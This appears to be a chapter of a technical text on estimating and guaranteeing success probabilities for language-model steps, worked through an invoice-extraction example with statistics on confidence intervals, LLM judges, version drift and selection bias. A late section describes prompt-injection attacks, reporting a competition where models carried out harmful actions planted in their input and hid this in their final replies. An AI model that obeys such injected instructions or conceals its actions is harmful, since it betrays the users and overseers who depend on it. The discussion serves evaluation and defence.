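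Even an expected cost doesn't distinguish frequent small errors from rare large ones. An error of €50 on one invoice in 100 and an error of €5,000 on one in 10,000 both cost 50 cents per invoice on average, but a small company may be able to absorb only the €50 error. The company could add a separate triple for large errors, with a postcondition such as "the payment is at most €1,000 off" and a much higher probability.

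### Recovery over time

A postcondition describes the state at the end of a step, but an agent that exchanges 20 messages with a supplier can break a rule in the fifth and comply again in the sixth. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore defines contracts for whole sessions. A contract contains hard constraints, such as "no personally identifiable information is emitted", which the agent must never break, and soft constraints, such as a professional tone, which it may break briefly.

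An agent satisfies a contract with parameters (p, δ, k) if two statements are true of every session that starts with the preconditions satisfied:

- With probability at least p, all hard constraints hold at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints that hold drops below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Suppose the contract for the supplier's messages has ten soft constraints, with p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. The agent may break one soft constraint at any time. If it breaks two or more, it must get back to breaking at most one within the next three messages and before the session ends. Breaking two in the last message therefore violates the contract.

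The definition gives p for each statement separately. If two statements each have p = 0.95, the union bound guarantees only that both hold in at least 90% of sessions. Session length isn't one of the three parameters, but it also matters because a longer session gives the agent more opportunities to fail.

The recovery requirement does not limit how often the agent breaks soft constraints. With k = 3, an agent could break several in each of three messages, comply in the fourth and start again. In a session of 20 messages, it would satisfy the requirement even though 15 were below the threshold.

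Bhardwaj illustrates the benefit of recovery with the familiar case of 100 independent steps at 0.99 each, which an agent completes without a violation with probability 0.366. If it repairs each violation in time with probability 0.95, it repairs all of them with probability at least

1 − 100 · 0.01 · 0.05 = 0.95

With recovery, the exact probability under his assumption of independence is 0.9995^100 = 0.951. It still falls exponentially as the session gets longer, but about 20 times more slowly than without recovery. He concludes that the decay becomes linear, but the linear formula is only the union bound.

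The probabilities with and without recovery also measure different things. The agent with recovery still commits at least one violation in 63% of sessions. That rate may be acceptable when the violation is an impolite sentence followed by an apology, but not when it is a payment that has already left the account, so the contract also needs hard constraints.

Recovery can vary much more between agents than compliance does. In Bhardwaj's tests with seven models, compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88% to 100%, while the recovery success rate ranged from 17% to 100%.

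Bhardwaj measures the severity of a violation by how far compliance drops, not by the damage the violation does. In the contract with ten soft constraints, forgetting the invoice number counts as severe as using an informal tone. He divides the number of steps an agent needs to recover by the severity, and treats a lower result as better. An agent that needs two steps scores 20 after a drop of 0.1 and 4 after a drop of 0.5, so the same delay counts as a better recovery when the violation was more severe.

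### Different meanings of δ and k

Papers that describe this definition disagree about what δ and k mean. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, gives his own parameters new meanings, and Bensalem and colleagues give them others:

| Source | δ | k |
|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj, original definition | The share of soft constraints an agent may break without having to recover | The number of steps it has to recover |
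| Bhardwaj, in the later paper on testing | A limit on a drift score | The number of consecutive observations over which the success rate must exceed p |
| Bensalem and colleagues | One minus the level of confidence | The length of the window in which the contract must hold |

The drift score combines the weighted share of broken constraints with a measure of how far the agent's mix of actions has moved from that of a compliant reference session.

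The parameters (0.95, 0.1, 3) therefore have three different meanings. Under the original definition, the agent has three steps to recover after breaking more than a tenth of its soft constraints. In *AgentAssay*, the agent's success rate over three consecutive observations must exceed 0.95, so it must succeed in all three, and its drift score must stay below 0.1. On Bensalem and colleagues' reading, we can be 90% confident that the contract holds with probability at least 0.95 over three steps. Increasing k makes the contract easier to satisfy under the original definition, because the agent has more time to recover, but harder to satisfy on Bensalem and colleagues' reading, because the agent has to comply for longer.

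Bhardwaj and colleagues later restated the original definition. They warn that some descriptions replace the soft guarantee with a stricter condition, that the share of broken soft constraints never exceeds δ. An agent that breaks three of ten soft constraints and recovers in the next message would violate this condition but could satisfy the original one.

*AgentAssay* includes a proposition that an agent that passes a test of its success rate also satisfies a (p, δ, k) contract with a slightly lower p, but the proof sketch bounds only the success rate and never uses δ. Two agents that both succeed in 96 of 100 trials can have very different drift scores, and the number of successes doesn't show how quickly either recovers from a violation.

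## Estimating the probability for a generative step

Nobody can derive p for a call like *extract* from the program's text or the model's parameters, so a company has to estimate it from runs. Suppose *extract* returns the right date and amount on 95 of 100 randomly drawn invoices. Leoveanu-Condrei's estimator gives 0.95 but doesn't show how far off this may be. A model with a true success rate of 0.90 would get at least 95 right in about 6% of such tests.

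A confidence interval gives the range of values of p that are compatible with the result. The guarantee then contains two probabilities, as in "*extract* succeeds with probability at least 0.887, with 95% confidence". The 0.887 is a lower bound on the probability that the next run succeeds on a random invoice. The 95% describes the testing method. If many companies calculated their intervals this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true p.

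### The Clopper–Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson published the standard exact method in 1934. The lower end of their interval is the value of p at which 95 or more successes in 100 runs would have a probability of only 2.5%:

Σ C(100, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(100−k) = 0.025, over k from 95 to 100

The lower end of the interval is about 0.887. The upper end is about 0.984, the value at which 95 or fewer successes would have a probability of 2.5%. If only a lower bound is needed, putting the whole 5% on that side gives 0.898.

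Many evaluations use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the measured success rate and n is the number of runs. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If every run succeeds, p̂(1 − p̂) is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point at 1, which would mean that the model never fails, even if n is only 20. In their simulations of tests with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

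| Method | 95 successes in 100 | 20 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 0.907 to 0.993 | 1 to 1 |
| Wilson | 0.888 to 0.978 | 0.839 to 1 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.887 to 0.984 | 0.832 to 1 |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, which is approximate, because Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary. For a guarantee, though, an interval that is slightly too wide is safer than one that is slightly too narrow.

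They also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a prior belief about p. If all values of p seem equally likely beforehand, then after 95 successes in 100 runs, the probability that the next run succeeds is 96/102, or about 0.941. This combines the two probabilities into one and fits the reading of p as a degree of belief, but it depends on the prior.

### The rule of three

Suppose *extract* makes no mistake in n runs. If its true failure rate is q, this happens with probability (1 − q)^n. The highest q that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

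(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is about −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, the failure rate may still be as high as 1% after 300 runs without a failure. A company that processes 50,000 invoices a year could therefore have 500 wrong ones.

### What a long chain costs

For the success rates of 20 steps to multiply to 0.9, each step needs a rate of 0.9^(1/20), or about 0.9948 rounded up. Showing this for one step at 95% confidence takes 569 runs without a failure.

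If a company tests all 20 steps this way, each of its 20 claims may have a 5% chance of being wrong, and the union bound gives no useful confidence that all of them are right. To be 95% confident in all 20, the company can allow each claim only a 0.25% chance of being wrong. Solving (1 − q)^n = 0.0025 gives 1,138 runs per step, or almost 23,000 calls in total.

These tests assess each step's average success rate over the inputs, and multiplying these averages does not give a lower bound on the probability that every step succeeds. The union bound gives one if all the steps are tested on the same inputs. It requires a success rate of 0.995 at each step, which raises the two figures to about 600 and 1,200 runs.

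Good steps will also often fail such a test. A step with a true success rate of 0.999 has only a 57% chance of completing 569 runs without a failure. A test that allows one failure needs about 900 runs.

If one can recognize a correct final result, testing the whole chain takes far fewer calls than testing each step separately. 29 complete runs without a failure, or 580 calls, are enough to show that the chain succeeds with probability at least 0.9, but the result applies only to that chain.

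### Stopping early

*AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj's framework for testing agents after a change, adds the verdict "inconclusive" for tests with too few runs to decide between "pass" and "fail". If the accounts department requires the success probability p to be at least 0.9, then 95 successes in 100 runs are inconclusive, because the 95% confidence interval, from 0.887 to 0.984, includes 0.9.

Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario, if the test may raise a false alarm 5% of the time and miss a real drop 10% of the time. This figure is correct for a drop from a known rate of 0.9 to 0.8. If the tester also has to estimate the old version's rate, each version needs about 210 runs. With 50 scenarios and complex agents that cost $5 to $15 per run, 100 runs per scenario would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Simple agents are far cheaper, and his 7,605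 test runs cost $227.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test can reduce the number of runs. After each run, the tester updates the ratio of the probability of the results so far under p = 0.8 to their probability under p = 0.9. A success multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.9 and a failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1. With the error rates above, the tester reports a drop once the ratio reaches 18 and rules it out once the ratio falls to about 0.105. The test therefore ends after five runs if they all fail, or after 20 if they all succeed. Bhardwaj reports 78% fewer runs with this method.

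Recalculating an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every run and stopping when it looks good is not valid, because the 95% applies only when the number of runs is fixed in advance. A tester who keeps checking has many chances to stop when the results happen to look good.

### Many runs on few invoices

All these calculations assume independent draws from the class of inputs. Suppose a tester picks 20 invoices at random, runs *extract* 50 times on each, and gets 900 successes in 1,000 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives an interval from 0.880 to 0.918. But if *extract* is always right on 18 of the invoices and always wrong on the other two, the 49 extra runs on each invoice add no information. The evidence is then 18 successes in 20 draws, which gives an interval from 0.683 to 0.988.

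The same mistake invalidates the rule of three. After 300 successful runs on ten invoices, *extract* may still fail every time on up to 26% of all invoices.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If f(s) is the probability of success on input s, the variance of the measured success rate, with K runs on each of n inputs, is

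(variance of f(s) + average of f(s) · (1 − f(s)) / K) / n

The first term comes from the choice of inputs, and the second from the model's sampling. More runs per input reduce only the second. The erratic model has the same f(s) on every invoice, so the first term is 0 and repeating an invoice reduces the variance as much as running a new one. For the consistent model, the second term is 0 and repeated runs don't reduce the variance at all. In Miller's example, where f(s) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second run per question reduces the variance by a third, and unlimited runs reduce it by only two thirds. For a fixed number of runs, using each input once therefore gives the lowest variance.

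Lowering the temperature makes the answers to each question more stable, but it doesn't make the test more precise. In another of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 turns every f(s) into 0 or 1. The second term disappears, but the first triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

Different inputs can also be related. For example, a company may receive ten invoices from each supplier, and each supplier may use the same layout for all ten. Statisticians call a group of related inputs a cluster. To get a standard error that accounts for clusters, one sums the deviations from the overall success rate within each cluster, squares each sum, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of runs.

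In the example with 20 invoices, each invoice is a cluster of 50 runs. The sum of deviations is 50 · 0.1 = 5 for each of the 18 good invoices and 50 · (−0.9) = −45 for each of the two bad ones. This gives

√(18 · 5² + 2 · 45²) / 1,000 = 0.067

The formula for independent runs gives 0.0095, which is seven times too small. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that does these calculations.

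For planning a test, there is a simpler formula. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance:

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of runs or inputs per cluster, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If ρ is 0.3 for invoices from the same supplier, a sample of ten invoices from each of 100 suppliers has a design effect of 3.7. Those 1,000 invoices give about as precise an estimate as 270 independent ones.

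*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well this works using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that creates variants of school mathematics problems by changing details in a template. The measured success rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points for 100 problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points for ten variants of each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were equally wide in both cases, but in the second they contained the true rate only 51% of the time.

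The effect is much smaller when the members of a cluster have less in common. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found a correlation of about 0.04 between tasks from the same software project. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects were only as informative as about 26 tasks chosen at random.

Clustered standard errors work badly with only a few clusters. In the invoice example, they give an interval of 0.9 ± 0.13, which extends above 1. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals were also too narrow in small tests. Qiu estimated ρ from other problems or earlier test results and used it to widen the ordinary intervals. The widened intervals contained the true rate 93–98% of the time for single attempts. A tester with an estimate of ρ from last year's invoices could do the same, but the best remedy is to include more suppliers.

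### Why sampling can't establish the worst case

A random sample gives an upper bound on the average failure rate, but a low average is compatible with frequent failure on rare inputs. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 has a layout on which *extract* always fails. A random test of 1,000 invoices has about a 90% chance of including none with that layout. If *extract* is right on all other invoices, the tester then sees 1,000 successes and correctly concludes that the average failure rate is below 0.3%, even though the worst-case p is 0.

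A larger sample doesn't solve this, because the layout could be rarer still. Running *extract* 300 times on one invoice gives an upper bound on the failure rate for that invoice, so a tester could establish a worst-case bound for a short, fixed list of inputs. Generalizing from a sample to all proper invoices requires an assumption about how f(s) varies between invoices, and the sample can't confirm that assumption for invoices unlike those in it.

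### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

So far, the tester has known the right date and amount for every invoice. For large tests, it is often cheaper to let another model judge the outputs. Suppose a judge accepts a = 95% of valid outputs and f = 20% of invalid ones. If a share θ of the outputs is valid, the pass rate is

r = θ · a + (1 − θ) · f

and solving for θ gives

θ = (r − f) / (a − f)

If a checker passes 95% of valid outputs and 20% of invalid ones, a pass rate of 65% means that (0.65 − 0.2) / (0.95 − 0.2) = 0.6, or 60%, of the outputs are valid. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test.

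With this judge, the uncorrected pass rate is higher than the true rate when fewer than 80% of outputs are valid and lower when more than 80% are. When 95% are valid, for example, the judge accepts only about 91%.

The rates a and f are also estimates. To find them, people have to label some outputs by hand, of which m1 turn out to be valid and m0 invalid. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula for the variance of θ when the judge has assessed n outputs:

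[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² · f(1 − f)/m0 + θ² · a(1 − a)/m1] / (a − f)²

Suppose n is 1,000 and the company has labeled 100 valid and 100 invalid outputs by hand. The approximate 95% intervals are:

| Calculation | Interval |
|---|---|
| Pass rate without correction | 0.62 to 0.68 |
| Corrected, with a and f known exactly | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| Corrected, with a and f estimated from 200 labels | 0.53 to 0.67 |

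The first interval is the narrowest, but it does not contain the true rate of 0.6. The last interval can't get much narrower without more labels. Even if the judge assessed a million outputs, that interval would still be about 0.55 to 0.65.

The judge adds almost nothing in this example, because labeling 200 random outputs by hand and counting the valid ones also gives an interval of about 0.53 to 0.67. The judge becomes worthwhile if it makes fewer mistakes or if the company can reuse the same labels for many later tests. Lee and colleagues work out when their method is more precise than human labels alone. They also propose labeling a small pilot sample first to find out whether valid or invalid outputs need more labels.

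Reusing labels is risky, though. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can be badly biased if the judge makes different mistakes on the model under test than on the labeled outputs. Suppose a new version of *extract* is also right 60% of the time, but its mistakes are more plausible, so the judge accepts 30% of them. The pass rate is then 0.69, and correcting it with the old values of a and f gives 0.65 instead of 0.60.

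This bias is proportional to 1/(a − f). For the randomly chosen judge in Iyengar's data, which accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones, the correction multiplies any error in the pass rate by about 2.4. Lee and colleagues say that their estimate remains unbiased when the tested outputs differ in distribution from the labeled ones. This is true if only the share of valid outputs changes, but not if a or f changes.

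### Disagreement between samples

Without any labels, a tester can still run *extract* twice on each invoice and compare the results. If the two amounts differ, at least one is wrong. By the union bound, the probability of a disagreement is therefore at most twice the error rate:

error rate ≥ disagreement rate / 2

If the two runs disagree on 8% of invoices, *extract* is wrong at least 4% of the time. This assumes that each invoice has only one right answer and that the comparison ignores differences in format, such as "1,840" versus "1840.00".

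Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested this on short programming tasks. They had 16 models write ten programs per task, ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs and checked whether the results matched. Disagreement between the programs revealed 69% of the tasks with errors on the MBPP benchmark and 66% on HumanEval.

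Agreement between the programs was much weaker evidence. On tasks where the programs never disagreed, the average error rate was still 19% on MBPP, compared with 30% over all tasks. On HumanEval, it was 5%, compared with 11%. In these errors, all the programs make the same mistake, as the consistent model does on the invoices it can't read.

Sampling more programs per task reveals more of the tasks with errors, but the gains shrink. For GPT-4o on MBPP, 2 programs revealed 40% of these tasks, 10 revealed 72% and 50 revealed 81%. A higher temperature also helped because it makes the programs more varied.

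Valentin and colleagues conclude that measuring disagreement can reliably replace an evaluation with known answers. Their evidence supports this for ranking models, but not for estimating p. The two methods ranked models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. However, the average disagreement rate on MBPP was 12%, which implies only that the error rate is at least 6%, and the actual error rate was 30%.

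### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The model's token probabilities do not directly give p. Their product is the probability that the model writes a particular text, which can be very different from the probability that the text is valid.

Suppose the model writes the right amount as "1,840", "1840" or "€1,840", each with probability 0.25, and a wrong amount with probability 0.25. The model is right 75% of the time, but each right text has a probability of only 0.25. If each of the 200 tokens in a valid letter has a probability of 0.95, the whole letter has a probability of about 0.00004. Conversely, a model that confuses the previous balance with the amount due may write the wrong figure with probability 0.99.

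Token probabilities are useful if the tester knows the right answer and it is a single token. At temperature 1, the probability of that token is exactly f(s). Miller recommends using it instead of a sampled answer here because it eliminates sampling noise. This doesn't work if the model reasons in writing before it answers, because the probability of the final token then depends on the sampled reasoning.

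One can also prompt the model to give a confidence level with each output. The tester then has to check how often outputs with a given confidence level are valid. If 160 out of 200 outputs with a stated confidence of 95% are valid, the tester should use 80% as the estimate for such outputs, with an interval of about 74% to 85%. This estimate applies only to that model, prompt and kind of input.

This calibration needs as many known answers as measuring p directly, but it may also show which invoices to check by hand. That works only if the model's stated confidence is lower on the invoices it gets wrong. The tests by Lin and colleagues suggest that agents' stated confidence is not a reliable guide here.

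### Weighted runs in PPDL

PPDL (Mandel, Baudart and colleagues, 2026) is a programming language that tracks uncertainty across several model calls. A developer writes the program once, and the software runs it several times and returns a list of possible outputs with a probability for each.

The language has two central operations. A model call draws a reply at random. A statement called "factor" adjusts the weight of the current run according to some check. The check may be a test written in code or a model judge that answers "true" or "false". For a judge, the factor is based on token probabilities:

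P(true) / (P(true) + P(false))

The weight of a run is the product of its factors, and the probability of an output is its share of the total weight.

Suppose PPDL runs *extract* five times on an invoice for €1,840. Three runs return 1,480, and the judge gives each a factor of 0.01. The other two return 1,840 and get 0.9 each. The correct amount then has a probability of 1.8/1.83, or about 0.98, although a majority vote would have chosen 1,480. Mandel and colleagues give a similar example in which one correct program, sampled alongside four wrong ones, receives a probability of 0.99988.

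But these probabilities always add up to 1, even if every output is wrong. If all five runs return 1,480 with a factor of 0.01, PPDL gives 1,480 a probability of 1. This probability is relative to the other outputs that PPDL has found and depends on how good the factors are, so it isn't the p of a Hoare triple. To use it as p, a company would have to calibrate it on invoices with known answers.

The judge's token probabilities can also be both extreme and inconsistent. In one of the paper's examples, the model writes plans for calculating a sequence of numbers. One plan contains the formula 3n(n + 1) + 1, which is wrong for this task, and the judge gives the plan a factor of more than 0.99999999. Another plan contains the same formula, written as 1 + 6 · n(n + 1)/2, and gets 0.0000004. The model may have corrected the formula later in the first plan, since the program based on that plan was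 right, but a factor so close to 1 is still hard to justify.

Mandel and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks, with five runs per problem. Weighting the runs gave a higher success rate than a majority vote in roughly two thirds of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. For one small model on the benchmark MBPP, the rate rose from 70% to 81%. For another on LiveCodeBench, a harder set of programming problems, weighting gave 8%, compared with 12.5% for the majority vote and 21% for a single run. The researchers acknowledge that the quality of the information in the factors limits the method, and they plan to calibrate the factors.

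PPDL can also use the weights while the program is still running. At each factor, it drops runs with low weights and continues with copies of the better ones, a technique called sequential Monte Carlo. This worked well for mathematical proofs, where a proof checker reports the number of errors after each attempt. With the same token budget, doing one run at a time solved about 73 of 244 problems, 40 independent runs solved 88, and 40 runs with copying solved 95.

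### Failures too rare to sample

By the rule of three, it takes three million runs without a failure to show that a call fails at most once in a million runs. Such rare failures matter for systems with many users. If each of 100,000 invoices has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such risks by extrapolation. They measure the probability that a model fails on each input, even when that probability is far too small for a failure to occur in the test. Most of the risk usually comes from the few inputs with the highest probabilities, so they study how the highest probability grows with the number of inputs.

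For each input with failure probability p_fail, they calculate the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p_fail)

They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of inputs that score higher. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst input in a much larger set. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line, but doesn't guarantee one.

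For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 invoices, one in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. The exponent of the probability has gone from −4 to −3, so it has shrunk to three quarters of its size. On a straight line, the same happens with every further factor of ten:

| Share of invoices | Failure probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 |
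| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.0056 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.021 |

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests with 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities.

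A factor of ten is a large error for a guarantee, but a developer can use the forecast to spot a problem that an ordinary test would miss. Because the forecast relies on only ten inputs, it can change considerably with a different test set. It also requires knowing very small probabilities, which Jones and colleagues mostly calculated from the token probabilities of one specific harmful reply. The same calculation would work for a known mistake in *extract*, such as returning the previous balance, but not for all wrong amounts at once.

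The method also assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as later inputs. If the ten worst invoices in the test are all blurred scans, the line describes how bad scans get in larger samples. It can't predict what happens when a supplier introduces a layout that *extract* has never processed.

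## Changed inputs, updated models and adversaries

Suppose a company tested *extract* on a large random sample of last year's invoices and found it right on 95% of them. Since then, the company may have taken on new suppliers, the provider may have replaced the model, or somebody may have worked out how to mislead it. Any of these changes can make 0.95 the wrong figure for a call made today.

### A new mix of invoices

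If only the inputs have changed, f(s), the probability of success on invoice s, is still the same for every invoice. Let w(s) be the probability with which invoice s used to arrive, and w′(s) its probability now. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

d = ½ · Σ |w(s) − w′(s)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no invoice in common. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so what some invoices gain, others lose, and d is the total amount that moves. The average success rate falls most if *extract* always succeeds on the invoices that lose probability and always fails on those that gain it. It then falls by d, and in the opposite case it rises by d:

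|Σ w′(s) · f(s) − Σ w(s) · f(s)| ≤ d

Suppose a new kind of invoice, such as photographs of handwritten bills, replaces a random 10% of the old ones. The distance is 0.1. *Extract* still succeeds on 95% of the other invoices, so if its success rate on the new kind is x, the new average is

0.9 · 0.95 + 0.1 · x

This is 0.855 if *extract* fails on every photograph and 0.955 if it succeeds on all of them. The general bound is wider, from 0.85 to 1, because it also covers cases in which the invoices that disappeared were unusually easy or hard.

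To find d, the company has to sort the invoices into classes. Hardly any invoice text occurs twice, so comparing this year's texts directly with last year's would give a value of almost 1. If the share of German invoices rises from 5% to 20%, and *extract* still succeeds on 98% of English and 40% of German ones, the new average is 0.8 · 0.98 + 0.2 · 0.40 = 0.864. The distance d is 0.15, so the bound alone would guarantee only 0.951 − 0.15 = 0.801. The figure of 0.864 depends on the assumption that this year's German invoices are no harder than last year's.

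A worst-case bound doesn't depend on the mix of invoices, as long as every new invoice satisfies the precondition. In Bensalem and colleagues' design for the care-home robot, the second layer checks whether the robot is inside its "operational design domain", the set of conditions for which somebody has certified it. Outside this domain the later guarantees are void, and the robot must restrict its plan or hand over to a person. Bensalem and colleagues list the gradual loss of guarantees under changing conditions as an open problem. For an average over inputs, the distance d partly answers this, since each percentage point of unfamiliar inputs lowers the success rate by at most one percentage point.

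### A new model under the same name

The bound on d assumes that f(s) stays the same, but a new model can change f(s) on every invoice. A triple therefore applies only to one model version with one configuration. A new version of *extract* also changes the states in which *record* starts, so the company has to measure *record* again even if *record* itself has not changed.

Callers often can't tell whether the model version has changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated version names, but many customers use undated aliases, and only two companies publish a central list of the versions their aliases currently point to. DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat for several successive versions since May 2024. None of the nine publishes enough information for an outsider to verify that the model it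 serves is the one in its safety evaluations. Even under a dated name, a provider can change the filters or hidden instructions around the model.

The software that runs the model can also change its results. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models with five such programs and a reference implementation. In each comparison, they kept the model, prompts and graphics card the same, set the temperature to 0 and sent one request at a time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small DeepSeek model solved 78.5% with the reference implementation and 61.9% with the program Ollama.

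Two of Ollama's defaults, adding a marker for the beginning of the text and penalizing the model for repeating words, explain much of this gap of 16.6 percentage points. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7. Most of the differences were far smaller, and a larger model's scores on the same problems varied by only 0.09 points. Even with the same defaults, differences in rounding could move a score by several points on a harder test with 198 questions.

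A single sentence in the instructions can also change the success rate. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic told its coding assistant Claude Code to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final reply. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, this instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests. After users complained about quality, the company ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. The instruction did not affect programs that called the models directly, so two customers using the same model could have had different success rates that week.

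### Updates that help on average

An update can raise a model's average score and still make it fail on inputs it used to handle. Sheng and Lu (2026) call such a failure a negative flip in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They compared old and new versions of small open models at temperature 0. On MBPP's programming tasks, each old version solved between 121 and 296 tasks, and its newer version failed on 17 to 40 of those. None of the warning signs they tested predicted these failures best for every update and every kind of task.

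If a new version of *extract* is right on 97% of invoices instead of 95%, up to 3% of all invoices may have gone from right to wrong, and these could all come from the Munich office. In that case, the new version can replace the old one in a triple about the average over all invoices, but not in one about German invoices.

A company can bound this risk before switching, without knowing the right answers, by running both versions on the same recent invoices and counting how often the date or amount differs. If the old version was right on an invoice and the new one is wrong, their outputs differ, so the success rate can't fall by more than the share of invoices where they differ. If 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen invoices give different outputs, the fall is at most about 2.9 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A clerk can then check those 20 invoices to see which version is right.

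*RADE* (2026) similarly proposes comparing the type of outcome, such as whether a system answers a request or passes it to a person. This comparison can't detect a change in an answer from 1,840 to 1,480, so the paper recommends scoring correctness as well. It also recommends testing each update on a fixed set of inputs and a fresh one.

A model's performance can vary even without an update. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months, with the version and settings fixed. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in its performance. The study covers only one task and one model, but it is a reason to spread a test over the week.

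*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models every day in the second half of August 2026, and the top three often swapped places. With about 100 tests, a single changed answer moves a score by about one point, so models with similar scores can swap places by chance. An earlier nine-day trial suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol had become worse within days, shortly before OpenAI reported changes to it, but such a short trial is weak evidence that those changes were the cause.

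### Inputs chosen to cause failure

An average over ordinary invoices guarantees nothing against an attacker, who looks for an invoice with a low f(s) and sends it on purpose. If attackers' invoices replace a random 1% of the total, the average falls from 0.95 to about 0.94 at worst. The financial loss can still be large, because the attacker also chooses the invoice amount.

Prompt injection means placing hostile instructions in the data that a model reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted as a success if the model carried out a harmful action and its final reply didn't reveal this. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, and the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5%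 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, and most real attackers know less. The rates therefore don't measure the probability that an invoice in the post will mislead a model.

A rate per attempt can also make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.005, the probability that at least one of 200 succeeds would be 0.63. In the competition, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the participants didn't seem to be running out of ideas.

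The figures also apply only to the versions tested, which date from 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organizers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026.

### A precondition that nobody can check

One could add "the text contains no hostile instructions" to the precondition of *extract*. The triple would then exclude attacks, and 0.95 could be a fair average for the remaining invoices. This is somewhat useful because it makes explicit what the tests didn't cover.

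To use a triple, somebody has to establish that its precondition holds, and a clerk who receives a new invoice doesn't know whether it does. If a share h of invoices is hostile, she can conclude only that *extract* succeeds on at least (1 − h) · 0.95 of all invoices, and the attackers determine h. A program that detects hostile text helps if it catches most of it, but its error rate on last year's attacks is also an average over inputs that attackers can change.

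A better precondition is one that ordinary code can test, such as "the sender is on the list of approved suppliers". This check reduces the number of possible attackers, though an approved supplier can still be dishonest or pass on text from someone else.

The company can also protect itself after the model call with ordinary code that allows a payment only to the bank account on file and only up to the amount of the purchase order. The postcondition "no payment exceeds its purchase order" then holds for every text, hostile or not, provided that the model can't change the orders. This postcondition is weaker than "the entry schedules a payment of A on D", but the company can prove it without measuring anything.

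### Picking the winner

Selection can inflate p even if nothing changes after the test. Suppose a programmer writes 20 prompts for *extract*, each with a true success rate of 0.90, and tests each on its own 100 invoices. Each prompt has only about a 6% chance of scoring 95 or more, but the probability that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.942^20 ≈ 0.70

and the best score is about 95 on average. If the programmer keeps the winner and reports its score as p, the estimate is about five points too high. Testing all the prompts on the same invoices usually makes the error smaller, because their scores then tend to rise and fall together.

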